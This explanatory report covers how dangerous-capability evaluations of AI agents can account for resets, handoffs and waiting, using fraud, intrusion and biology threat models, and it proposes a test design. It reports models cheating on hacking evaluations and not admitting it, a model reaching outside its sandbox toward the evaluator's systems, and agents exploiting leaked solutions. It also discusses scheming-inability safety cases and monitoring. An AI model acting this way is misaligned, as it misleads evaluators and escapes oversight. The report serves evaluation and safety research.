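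This weakens the case for caring about very long runs only if the attempts are independent and somebody can pick the best. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped most on questions that models answer without tools, and least on tasks where the agent's changes to its environment persist. Real targets also remember earlier attempts. A fraud victim who has caught one lie will still know about it in the next session, and a company that has noticed one break-in may close that route. Fresh attempts can largely replace persistence for writing malicious software in private, but not for maintaining a relationship that has to last three months.

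### Tests that last for weeks because people do the work

Some dangerous capability evaluations run for weeks, but people carry out the project rather than AI agents. The longest is an eight-week laboratory trial by the research organisation Active Site, published in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together represent a virology workflow.

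The AI models made no clear difference to how many people completed the workflow. 5.2% of the AI group did so, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a gap that chance easily explains. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group succeeded, but even this fell just short of statistical significance. The models dated from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about what current models would add.

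Over eight weeks, participants had to wait for cells to grow, repeat failed experiments and work with the results of what they had done days before, none of which short tests of biological knowledge include. But the participants kept track of the project, and the models only advised them, so we can't tell from the completion rates whether an assistant that remembered the whole project would have helped more.

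By contrast, in Gressel and colleagues' week-long romance-scam trial, the agent itself had to keep track of the project. The trial was small, but it is one of the few tests of a harmful ability that include both resets and real waiting.

### What the rules for evaluators ask for

Evaluators have to decide how much help to give a model before they judge what it can do, and some rules address this decision. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which AI companies can sign to show that they comply with EU law, asks signatories to elicit a model's capabilities as well as the people who might misuse it could. It also asks them to test the model in the way they expect people to use it, for instance with equivalent software and tools. It lists adjusting the amount of computation a model may use during a test as one way to avoid underestimating its capabilities.

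These rules can require a test of persistence even if they don't mention one. If the threat is a fraudster who could build a simple long-running agent, an evaluator who tests the model in a single session gives the model less help than the fraudster could.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* addressed long projects more directly. It listed "long-range autonomy" as a research category. Research categories cover abilities that could lead to severe harm but don't yet meet the company's criteria for formal tracking. OpenAI described long-range autonomy as carrying out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The Zero Energy agents have since done roughly that in a simulated network. AISI says the result supports OpenAI's judgement that both models have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, for cyber capability.

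McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish results for a range of budgets, describe their procedures explicitly, and compare models at equal budgets. AISI already tests models at several budgets and is developing a way to find the smallest budget that gives a meaningful result, by checking whether more tokens still let agents complete harder tasks. It has no equivalent measure for the other conditions. Readers could see which interruptions an agent had survived if reports stated how often the harness compacted the history, whether any run crashed, and whether anything in the environment changed.

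The table below compares the main evaluations by the conditions they include. It leaves out the memory benchmarks and MirrorCode, which test some of the same conditions but only on harmless work.

| Evaluation | Long work | Resets | Handoffs | Waiting | Changing world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon tasks (METR) | Up to 27 human hours at 50% success | Not a separate condition; depends on the harness | No | For programs to finish, not for people | No; the tasks are self-contained |
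| The Last Ones (AISI) | About 20 expert hours | Yes, through compaction | No | No planned gaps | No active defenders |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | Median runs of 15.4 and 42.6 hours | Not a separate condition | No | No planned gaps | No active defenders |
| Romance-scam trial (Gressel and colleagues) | Little work per day, for a week | Yes, every morning | No | Overnight and between messages | Yes; the volunteers' lives and replies |
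| Laboratory trial (Active Site) | Eight weeks, by people | People keep track of the project | Repeated exchanges between person and model | For cells to grow and experiments to finish | Yes; living material and failed experiments |

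## Should capability assessments model persistence?

A test that leaves out resets, handoffs and waiting can overstate the danger from a model that can do each step but loses track of the project between steps. It can also understate the danger if notes, successor agents and a large token budget would let a model finish a project that doesn't fit into one short run.

### How a short test can err in both directions

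An assessor who relied on separate scores would have wrongly judged the canteen's agent, which forgot the plumber, able to complete its project. A good average score can hide this weakness. When Froger and colleagues removed the resets between tasks, the share of tasks that a model solved in every attempt fell in eight of nine comparisons, including some in which the average score hardly changed. Consistency matters more than the average to a fraudster, who can't rerun a three-month relationship.

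Assessments can understate a model's capability because of a token limit, which AISI warns cuts off the longest tasks first, or because of what surrounds the model. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, evaluation can fail when testers assess components separately but the harmful behaviour emerges from their combination. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) points out that operators routinely replace the model behind an agent's memory. A stronger model could then inherit months of notes from a weaker one, a combination that nobody tested before release.

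These errors don't cancel out, because they can affect different harms. The same short test might overstate a model's ability to run a fraud, which requires the agent to remember what it told the victim, and understate its ability to break into a network, where access survives a reset.

### When a low score is the argument for release

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls this an inability argument and notes that it assumes the model performed as well as it could in the tests. For such an argument, understating the model's ability is a more serious error than overstating it, since the developer may release a model that can do what the tests seemed to rule out. Overstating it can delay a useful model or lead to safeguards that obstruct honest users, but the developer can correct that error with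 further tests while still in control of the model.

In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic judged the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 to be very low but not completely negligible. Sabotage risk here means the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute to a later catastrophe. According to METR's review (2025), one of the general claims behind this judgement was an inability argument, that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous action.

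The argument was less prominent in the next year's report, on Opus 4.6. According to METR (2026), the first two general claims were now about the model's goals and Anthropic's tests of whether it behaves as intended. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* lists limited reliability on complex tasks under a narrower claim, that the model could not undermine those tests.

Inability arguments can also be unclear about what they cover. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" meant only the language model or also its harness, tools and long-term memory. They found that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on the chosen tasks,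 but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case that builds on Google DeepMind's. One of its unresolved, high-severity doubts is that memory and accumulated context may give an agent abilities that the tested model lacked. It adds that many of its doubts would defeat an argument based on inability alone, but matter less when the developer also relies on oversight and other safeguards.

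To weigh a test result, Barrett and colleagues ask whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They give no numbers, because the probabilities are so subjective, but invented ones show why persistence matters. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model can or cannot sustain a particular fraud. A model that can't sustain it fails the test 95% of the time. A model that can sustain it still fails a short test 60% of the time, because one session leaves too little time to build trust. After a failure, the chance that the model can sustain the fraud is still

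0.5 × 0.60 / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 39%.

If a capable model failed a test with resets and waiting only 10% of the time, a failure would lower the chance that the model is capable to about 10%. But the failure rate would be that low only if evaluators gave the agent a good way to keep notes. With a bad one, capable models would fail often, and the longer test would cost more to run while providing false reassurance.

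### The same evidence about tidy tasks, read in opposite ways

The best-known dispute about short tests concerns METR's time horizons. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A computer scores every task, none involves other agents, few limit the agent's resources, and few punish a single mistake. The environment usually changes only when the agent acts. On the messier half of the tasks, no model in METR's original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure is poor evidence about current ones. Epoch AI adds that real jobs combine tasks that are hard to separate.

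Witkin also points to an experiment in which METR's engineers fixed problems in METR's software 5 to 18 times faster than hired testers did. He concludes that the human completion times used to calculate the time horizons are too long and make the models look more capable than they are.

Samuel Albanie used the same experiment to predict that horizons would soon rise faster than the trend. In a comment on METR's original paper, he attributed the engineers' speed mainly to what they already knew about the project. Agents can absorb such background much faster than people, but their developers seldom give them the chats, emails, plans and old bug reports that a new employee would pick up. Albanie called this unused information "context overhang". A note below the comment, added after METR tested OpenAI's o3 model, marks his prediction as correct. The result doesn't confirm his explanation,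 because METR's tasks still required little background.

METR accepts much of the criticism and mainly defends the trend rather than any particular model's horizon. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports that defence. METR also concedes that its tasks can't show whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace a person for three years with no feedback, or only with ordinary feedback from a manager.

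Both readings could apply to persistent agents. If an agent's notes preserve what it has learned, it is no longer a newcomer three weeks into a project, and a test that starts it from scratch may understate what it can do. If the notes lose that knowledge, the agent starts each session as a newcomer and has to relearn the project before it can continue.

### Memory may change what an agent does

*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* compares an agent without lasting memory to a person who can't form new memories, who could do simple office work from written instructions but would be maddening to supervise on anything with exceptions. The essay suggests that METR's tasks may in effect have been selected for needing little memory. It also argues that learning can change an agent's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. For example, an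 agent with a goal of helping people might conclude that "people" includes AI systems, and store that conclusion for later sessions.

Less exotic changes seem more likely. The canteen's agent might record that the finance officer approves purchases faster when the email says "urgent", and then label every later request urgent. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that evaluators test the effects of outdated memories and whether an attacker's influence carries over between sessions. A test of a fresh model can't reveal either, because the model has no earlier sessions.

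Permission to act can also persist. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes this from remembering events, keeping learned skills and resuming paused work, and says durable permissions create a "qualitatively different risk" from durable memory. An agent that has its notes but no login can only plan, while one that still has its login can act even after losing the notes that explain why it has access and which limits came with it. The paper therefore recommends reporting each kind of persistence separately.

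There is still little evidence of lasting changes in behaviour, although agents in Froger and colleagues' pilot run kept exploiting the hidden solutions once they had found them. Such changes matter most for harm that nobody requested, as in the July incidents. In deliberate misuse, such as fraud, the user already wants the harm, so the main question is how much memory adds to the agent's ability.

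### Can a human operator supply the continuity?

The model's own persistence might not matter, because an operator can keep the notes, restart the agent and remind it of the goal. Evaluators imply this when they have people run the project and measure only how much a model's advice helps, as in Active Site's laboratory trial. The argument is fairly strong for biological weapons work, because the person at the bench has to keep track of the samples anyway. It also holds for espionage directed by experts who know what they are looking for.

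However, having an operator who supplies the continuity doesn't make short tests safe to rely on in general. An agent that loses track of a project on its own may still be dangerous when someone briefs it, so failing a persistence test would be little reassurance in these cases.

The operator's time also limits how many projects can run at once. A fraudster who spent five minutes a day briefing an agent on each of 50 victims would need more than four hours a day. An agent that reliably remembered all 50 histories would remove most of that work. AISI found that larger token budgets improved attacks on its cyber ranges without requiring any particular technical skill from the operator. The objection is therefore weak for large-scale fraud and for intrusions by people who couldn't direct the work themselves, and it fails completely for agents that pursue a harmful project nobody assigned.

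### Do long tests cost too much and finish too late?

METR's existing evaluations typically take one to two weeks. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in about a day, but the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repairs, and people have to review suspected cheating. The average romance fraud in TSB's data lasted 95 days. A test of that length would have taken longer than the two and a half months between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

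In the 2025 AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher said that paying people to attempt tasks lasting weeks or months would become expensive, and that creating the tasks cost even more. Rein was explaining why time horizons are hard to extend and did not argue against testing persistence.

Much of this cost comes from comparing agents with people. An evaluator can measure how much interruptions hurt an agent's performance by testing the same agent with and without them, which doesn't require knowing how long people take. Rein estimated that running an agent on METR's longer tasks cost at most a tenth as much as paying an expert, and an agent uses no tokens while it waits. Fraud is harder to test cheaply because a realistic test of manipulation needs human participants, as *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* notes.

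A late test result can still be useful if the developer hosts the model, because the developer can then restrict it. Once a developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't recall them. Starting the test early on an unfinished version helps only partly, because later versions may be more capable. When a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower, AISI warned that such jumps in ability don't always require a new model release.

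Evaluators can also study how the company already uses a model internally. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on this kind of access, though it concerned the pace of AI research rather than harmful projects. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusions properly.

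The objection is strongest for laboratory work, whose pace depends on living material, and for espionage that lasts months. It is weak for intrusions that take hours or days. Gressel and colleagues' trial shows that a one-week test of trust-building fraud is also feasible.

### Do the results measure the harness or the model?

A good note-keeping system can make a forgetful model look persistent. AISI acknowledges that its tests of larger token budgets can't precisely separate the harness's contribution from the model's. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment in which long-term memory raised success by 5.6 percentage points and tools raised it by 3.3. The improved harness also transferred to four model families, so part of a persistence score can come from software that isn't specific to the model being tested.

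Froger and colleagues found evidence that the model matters too. Without resets, DeepSeek v4 Pro did worse in both of their harnesses, while the other two models' performance changed little on average. They conclude that managing carried-over state is a "model-level capability". But three models and two harnesses are a small sample, and each harness was used for a different kind of task.

For a threat model, it may be right to measure the model and harness together, since a criminal also needs a harness to use a model as an agent. Rein told AXRP that there is a trade-off between tests that isolate one skill and realistic tests that directly inform decisions such as whether to deploy a system, and that he leaned towards realism. However, if an agent loses track of a project with one harness, an assessor learns little about what a criminal could do with a better one.

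The objection therefore holds when an assessor wants to rank models, or when a developer offers a model only inside a product whose memory the developer controls. In the second case, the assessor can test the product. Among the threat models, the objection is strongest for fraud, where almost everything the agent needs to remember is in its notes or chat history. It is weaker for intrusions, because the compromised network preserves some of the agent's progress whichever harness the attacker uses.

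### Will progress close the gap before anyone builds the tests?

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly forecasts can become outdated. On 14 January, when the record time horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the longest at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, and the forecast already looked much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

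Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't conclude that new tests are pointless, but the pace suggests that models may pass a persistence test soon after evaluators finish building it. Froger and colleagues' results also suggest this, because the strongest models lost little without resets and training removed most of a weaker model's disadvantage.

As agents get better at carrying a project forward, tests of separate steps overstate their abilities less. But short tests understate them more, because agents that lose little at each handoff can make full use of months of time and a large budget. An inability argument based on short tests would therefore become weaker, and evaluators would need a persistence test to detect this.

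The gap may also close faster for some harms than for others. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The objection is therefore most plausible for intrusions, where an attacker can often see immediately whether a step worked, and least plausible for fraud, where the result may be unclear for weeks.

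### Are short tests with cautious thresholds enough?

Instead of modelling persistence, an evaluator could set the alarm level of a short test low enough to allow for what the test leaves out. Google DeepMind appears to do something similar to allow for progress between tests. Barrett and colleagues report that the company sets "alert thresholds" for its tests. If a model stays below one, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test won't reach the dangerous level either.

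A safety margin works only if evaluators know roughly how large the error could be. In AISI's hacking exercises, a larger token budget alone raised the strongest models' horizons about sevenfold, so a threefold margin would not have been enough. Lowering the threshold also can't make a test measure an ability it never uses. For example, if a test has no resets, an agent's judgement about which facts to save doesn't affect its score. A single threshold on separate coding problems would not have distinguished between the three models in Froger and colleagues' study, even though DeepSeek did clearly worse when working on problems in sequence.

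Short tests are enough in some cases:

- **The harm is fast.** Barrett and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, where faulty software sent out more than four million orders within 45 minutes in 2012 and lost over $460 million. Data theft that begins minutes after an intrusion is a similar case.
- **The model fails a step that the project can't do without.** If evaluators tried hard to bring out its best performance and nobody else can supply the step, better notes won't help. This could apply to the desk work for a biological weapon, but only if the person at the bench couldn't do that step either.
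- **The result couldn't change the decision.** OpenAI already places GPT-6 Astra at its highest level for cyber capability, so evidence of persistence can't raise the rating. It could still influence the choice of safeguards, for instance by showing whether the company needs to watch for attacks spread over several sessions.

### The questions of fact behind the disagreement

Part of the disagreement is about how much risk to accept, but much of it depends on facts that evaluators could investigate.

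| Question | Answer that favours short tests | Answer that favours testing persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Do models keep the same ranking after testers add resets and waiting? | Yes, so a short score can stand in for a longer test | No, models with equal short scores diverge |
| Can agents recover what they lose? | Usually, from the target system or an operator | Often not, or only by alerting somebody |
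| How much of an operator's time does persistence save? | Little, because attackers supervise each project closely anyway | Enough to let one person run many more projects |
| Does skill at work with quick feedback carry over to work with slow feedback? | Yes, so success at software projects predicts success at fraud | No, so each threat model needs its own evidence |

The ranking question may be the easiest to investigate, because evaluators can run the same models with and without interruptions. Froger and colleagues' study supports testing persistence, but it covers only three leading models on harmless tasks. In 2025 Rein told AXRP that METR had not yet checked whether results on its tasks predict results on a deliberately different set of tasks.

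Answering the question about operators' time requires evidence from criminals as well as from models. The scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed said forced labour was cheaper than full automation, which suggests the time saved was not yet worth the price. That could change as agents become cheaper, even if their abilities stay the same.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* finds much stronger public evidence that agents can complete bounded episodes than that they can manage obligations over weeks or months.

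## How could a test with resets, handoffs and delays be built?

Evaluators can measure how much interruptions reduce an agent's performance on a harmless project with the same pattern of resets, handoffs and delays as the threat model, and use existing tests for the harmful steps. A harmless project also avoids refusals, which could be mistaken for a failure to continue. This design assumes that an agent that loses track of harmless work would also lose track of harmful work. Evaluators could check this assumption by forcing resets in some runs on a cyber range and comparing the drop in performance with the drop on the harmless project.

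### A month in the canteen kitchen

Suppose the school asks an agent to refit the canteen kitchen within 30 simulated days. The agent has to buy a dishwasher and an oven, book a plumber and an electrician, keep to a budget and get the finance officer's approval. Language models play the people who answer its emails. The evaluator resets the agent three times and changes something during each gap.

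| Reset | Who continues | Change during the gap | What the next session should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3, after the last quote | The same model in a new session | The cheapest supplier withdraws its offer | Choose again and ask for a new approval |
| Day 10, after the orders | A different model | The password for the ordering site expires | Get a new password without ordering twice |
| Day 17, before the delivery | The different model in a new session | The dishwasher is delayed; the electrician never replies | Move the plumber and chase the electrician |

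Later steps must depend on earlier ones, because a series of independent questions can't reveal lost memory. For example, the plumber might mention on day 2 that any change needs two days' notice, a fact the agent doesn't need until day 18. *CTXAgent* (2026), a study of agents that manage their own context, builds its test sessions this way and controls the distance between a fact and its use.

The timing of resets, handoffs and delays should match the threat model. For example, a test could use tutoring as a stand-in for fraud that relies on building trust. The agent would tutor 50 simulated students for three months, and each student would remember what the agent told them.

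### Where to cut, and who takes over

Evaluators should fix the reset points in advance so that they can't pick flattering ones. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) used three events in a programming agent's log: its first change to the code, its first test result, and its first change after a failed test. At each point they froze the files and started a fresh agent with no history, the full history, free-form notes or notes with fixed headings. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) chose points by the number of steps the first model had taken. Events work better for a project that involves waiting, because "the order has gone out" marks the same stage in every run, while step 40 may not.

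Changing the model partway through a task can itself affect the results. Ganz and colleagues found that a stronger model taking over a programming task from a weaker one recovered less than half of the difference between their success rates if it inherited the full history, and did better if it inherited only the changed files. When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, removing the history made the results worse. The kitchen test therefore needs a comparison in which the first model continues after day 10, so that evaluators can tell the effect of the reset from the effect of the new model.

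The evaluator must also decide whether to warn the agent before a reset. A planned reset gives it a chance to write good notes, but a crash doesn't, so the test should include both.

### Skipping the waiting time

*SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing system with a clock that runs normally while the agent works and jumps to the next event when nothing is happening. Programs on the agent's computer see the simulated date, so notes and reminders carry the right dates. A scenario covering 40 calendar days took a median of 5.9 hours to run.

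An agent's thinking has to take some simulated time, and test designers disagree about how much. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in a simulated office for a day and counts every model turn as 30 simulated seconds, so a slow server can't cause a missed deadline. *Gaia2* (2026) uses simulated phone apps and keeps the clock running while the model thinks, so a slow model can miss something. A fixed time per turn suits the kitchen project, where judgement matters more than speed.

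The agent should set its own reminders, because an evaluator who wakes it at the right moments has done part of its work. It also needs a sensible way to wait. In *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), agents had to watch websites for up to 40 minutes. GPT-5.4 completed 69 of 100 tasks, at a median cost of $0.48, with a tool that woke it when the page met a condition. With an ordinary sleep command it completed 56, at a median of $4.65, and mostly failed by giving up too early. In 20 of the tasks the awaited event never happens, so an agent can't pass by guessing that it has, and the silent electrician serves a similar purpose.

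Published tests also change the world while an agent is away. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), where agents run simulated firms for 90 days, sales and expired stock update overnight. Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026) propose WaitBench in *The Agent Board*. This benchmark would add late, early and duplicate events and other faults, but they have tried only three of its nine parts. No published test appears to let a password expire between sessions. SCLATE comes closest to combining the elements. It includes session restarts, skipped time and outside changes, but not handoffs between models or tests of harmful abilities. Gressel and colleagues' romance-scam trial tested a harmful ability, but used only one kind of notes throughout.

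### What a simulated clock cannot reproduce

A simulated finance officer can take two days to answer, but won't become impatient unless the script calls for it or the model playing the officer acts it out. Hunt and colleagues warn that simulated time and people may hide behaviour that appears only with real time and real people. This is the most serious limitation for fraud tests, because skipping three weeks can't show whether a person's trust would have grown or faded.

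The script also contains only the changes its designers thought of. Real projects can be disrupted by unplanned software updates, full disks and colleagues who leave without notice. The timing of planned events may also be unrealistic, as Maldaner and colleagues acknowledge about their own scenarios.

Some software is hard to run on a simulated clock. Web browsers use the time to check security certificates, pace page updates and display labels such as "posted 5 minutes ago", so every part of the simulation must follow the same clock, which a real outside website won't do. A simulation of laboratory work can skip the night a culture needs to grow, but someone has to decide in advance whether it grew.

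Evaluators could check whether the faster version gives misleading results by doing a few runs in real time, with volunteers in place of simulated people. Each run would take a month, but several can be done in parallel.

### Four conditions on one task

To find out why an agent fails after a reset, evaluators can run the same project in four conditions. The conditions have the same delays and outside changes and differ only in what each new session receives. The success rates here are invented.

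| Condition | What the agent has after each reset point | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted | The whole history, with no reset | 60% |
| Complete notes | The full project state, compiled by the evaluator | 57% |
| Own notes | Whatever the agent wrote down | 42% |
| No notes | The original request and the mailbox | 10% |

With its own notes, the agent loses 60 − 42 = 18 percentage points. With complete notes it would still lose 60 − 57 = 3 points, which are due to the reset itself. The other 57 − 42 = 15 points are due to information missing from the agent's notes. The last row shows that the agent can seldom reconstruct the project from its surroundings, so even incomplete notes add 32 points.

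Better notes would remove most of the loss that lowered success to 42%, and a criminal might get them from a better harness or write them personally. The assessor should therefore treat a 57% success rate as achievable for an attacker. If complete notes had raised success only to 45%, better note-keeping would not help an attacker much.

Hunt and colleagues ran a small version of this comparison. A simulated agent moved up to 200 database tables, started a long job and stopped. When it resumed, it had to report four facts, including how many tables it had moved. In the longest version, it succeeded in all 20 runs with its full history, and in all 20 with a note written from a checklist of the facts it would need. With a note it wrote without the checklist, it succeeded in one of 20 runs. In 17 of the 19 failures, only the number of tables was missing. With an empty note, it always failed.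 The pilot used one small model and four short facts, so the size of the gap may not carry over to real projects.

Compiling complete notes is the hardest part to get right. The simulator can list every message, order and promise automatically, but the notes must not contain anything not learned in the earlier sessions. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) have a model write structured notes from the visible history without seeing the correct answers. A separate condition reveals the answers as a reference, much like the perfect-memory condition in Bian and colleagues' benchmark. The notes must also stop at the reset, because the agent no longer has to discover the expired password if they mention it.

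The uninterrupted condition can be run only if the whole history fits in one context window. Its score also isn't a strict upper limit, since a long history can make an agent less accurate. An agent with complete notes could therefore score above 60%, which would mean that the reset helped.

Agents in the no-notes condition may still be able to retrieve information from earlier sessions. When Jung and colleagues switched off the agents' memory, the harness still let them search old transcripts. Gemini-3.7F did so far more than other models and recovered rules from earlier sessions, which probably helped it get the highest scores without memory. Agents might also email notes to themselves. Unless evaluators block these routes, they will be measuring something other than forgetting.

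### How many runs?

An 18-point difference can arise by luck if each condition has only a few runs. Evaluators usually want a test that would detect a real difference 80% of the time (its power), while raising a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is none. For success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed in each condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

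For 60% and 42%, this gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2436) / 0.0324, or about 117.

| Comparison | Difference | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Own notes and no notes | 32 points | 26 |
| Uninterrupted and own notes | 18 points | 117 |
| Complete notes and own notes | 15 points | 170 |
| Uninterrupted and complete notes | 3 points | 4,200 |

With 117 runs in each condition, evaluators could establish that interruptions hurt performance, but their estimate of the 3-point difference would have a margin of error of about 13 points. They could say that the reset itself probably does little harm, but not whether it does any.

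Testing four conditions with 117 runs each would take 468 runs. At $168 per run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy, the total would be about $79,000, so the objection to the cost has some merit. But using fewer runs is risky. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), one way of managing the history scored 84.2% in a single run of a customer-service benchmark but 47.4% over three runs.

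The formula also treats every run as independent. Repeating the kitchen refit 117 times would show how the agent handles that kitchen, but little about other projects. It would be better to spread the runs over perhaps 30 projects and use the same projects in every condition.

### Starting from saved midpoints

Much of the cost comes from repeating the days before the reset. Evaluators can instead run the project once up to day 10, save the mailbox, files, simulator and history, and start all four conditions from that copy. KC and Budathoki used this method to get 181 midpoints from 75 tasks and 724 continuations for each model that took over.

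Shared midpoints also make the comparison more precise, because an easy or difficult beginning affects every condition equally. Only midpoints where two conditions end differently provide evidence about which is better. With Qwen as the successor, the full history led to success at 17 midpoints where the files alone failed, and the reverse happened at 6. The success rates differed by only 6 percentage points, but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large less than 4% of the time. Detecting a difference of this size with 80% power would take about 270 shared midpoints, compared with more than 1,000 runs per condition if the runs were unrelated.

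In the kitchen example, suppose that both agents succeed at 36% of midpoints, only the uninterrupted agent at 24%, only the agent with its own notes at 6%, and neither at the remaining 34%. The success rates are still 60% and 42%, but about 70 midpoints are enough. Running both conditions from each midpoint takes 140 shorter runs instead of 234 full ones.

Midpoints have two drawbacks. A continuation with one reset doesn't show how losses build up over several resets, so evaluators still need some full-length runs. And if they reuse one model's midpoints to test another, every continuation becomes a handoff between models, with the effects that Ganz and colleagues found, so each model should have its own midpoints.

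### Scoring more than success

A single pass or fail leaves out most of the information from a month-long run, so evaluators can score each requirement separately, such as a valid approval or a plumber booked for the right day. They should also report how often the agent met all the requirements. Li and colleagues found that the two measures can move in opposite directions. For the model Kimi K2, replacing the latest part of the transcript with structured notes lowered the average share of requirements it met from 83% to 79%, but raised the share of tasks in which it met them all from 27.5% to 36.5%.

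Effort also matters because repeated work can expose an intrusion. In KC and Budathoki's study, successors given notes or a history took 20% to 59% fewer steps, while the gains in success were smaller and often statistically uncertain.

Some requirements should specify what the agent must not do. Such requirements make up 29% of the 566 checks in CoworkerBench. In one case, an agent failed because it offered an advertiser a television slot before the sales manager had approved it, even though it later tried to withdraw the offer. The kitchen test could similarly count duplicate orders, unapproved spending and forgotten promises.

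The checks themselves need testing. For each task, Barres and colleagues require a correct example run to pass every check and about seven deliberately wrong runs to fail the relevant checks. They also discard any run in which a scripted event didn't happen as written. Without this rule, an evaluator might blame the agent for ignoring a delay notice that the simulator never sent.

### More than one harness

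Testing with one harness isn't enough, as Jung and colleagues' results show. They ran ten models through 30 simulated workdays with different harnesses and memory systems. In Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 answered 46% of the rounds correctly with the built-in memory and 70% with Mem0, an added memory system. But no memory system was best for every model, and adding one sometimes made results worse.

Since an attacker can choose a harness, evaluators should report the best result they can get as well as the results with a common harness. They should choose the best harness on practice projects and then test it on new ones, because picking the highest of ten noisy scores would exaggerate the agent's ability. To isolate the value of memory, they can follow *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents. It compares each agent with and without access to its earlier sessions, keeping the model,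 prompt, tools and limits the same.

### Reading transcripts and catching cheats

A success is evidence of persistence only if the agent achieved it without cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat on hacking exercises. Methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. When asked afterwards, models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

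AISI therefore combines an automated monitor with people who read transcripts. A monitor needs specific questions. When Barres and colleagues asked models to grade runs without the list of checks, four of the five models missed more than half of the failures. For long projects, evaluators could have people read the few steps before and after every reset in full, because information should disappear there, plus a random sample of the rest. If an agent knows something after a reset that isn't in its notes, it may have recovered the fact honestly, or it may have found a leak.

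Reviewers should also separate faults in the test from failures by the agent. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study by government bodies from several countries, used separate labels for complete harmful actions, partial ones and technical failures that made a run impossible to judge. In a persistence test, reviewers also need to distinguish accidental crashes from those the evaluators planned as part of the task.

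### Leftovers from earlier runs

A persistence test must keep an agent's notes between sessions but erase them between runs. If an agent finds notes from an earlier run, its score no longer shows what it can do alone. This happened in AISI's July incident.

*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), which tests whether agents keep a stable identity across conversations, gives each run a new private folder that all its sessions share and keeps the expected answers in a separate process. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes simulated websites that start in the same state each time. Evaluators could test their clean-up between runs by having one run leave a harmless marker everywhere it can write, then searching for the markers at the start of the next run. No published evaluation appears to report such a check.

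### Why long tests need stronger isolation

A longer run gives an agent more opportunities to find a way out of the test. If it had a 0.1% chance of finding one in any given hour, the chance would be about 0.2% over two hours and about 9.5% over a hundred (1 − 0.999^100). The chance could be higher for an agent with good notes, because it could avoid repeating failed attempts.

Impossible tasks increase the pressure on an agent to go outside the test environment. AISI describes a hacking exercise that a configuration error had made unsolvable. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems. Evaluators should therefore confirm that a task is solvable before giving an agent a month to work on it.

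The kitchen project can run without live internet access, using simulated suppliers and passwords that work nowhere else. Jung and colleagues also run the agent under a restricted user account that can't read the grading data. The simulated clock makes supervision easier, since people can watch a six-hour run from start to finish but would have to watch a month-long one in shifts.

Persistence also makes a run harder to stop, because a timer, an incoming email or another agent may start a new session after the current one ends. Evaluators need a single control that ends the session, cancels every scheduled restart and disables the agent's credentials, and they should test it before the first long run.
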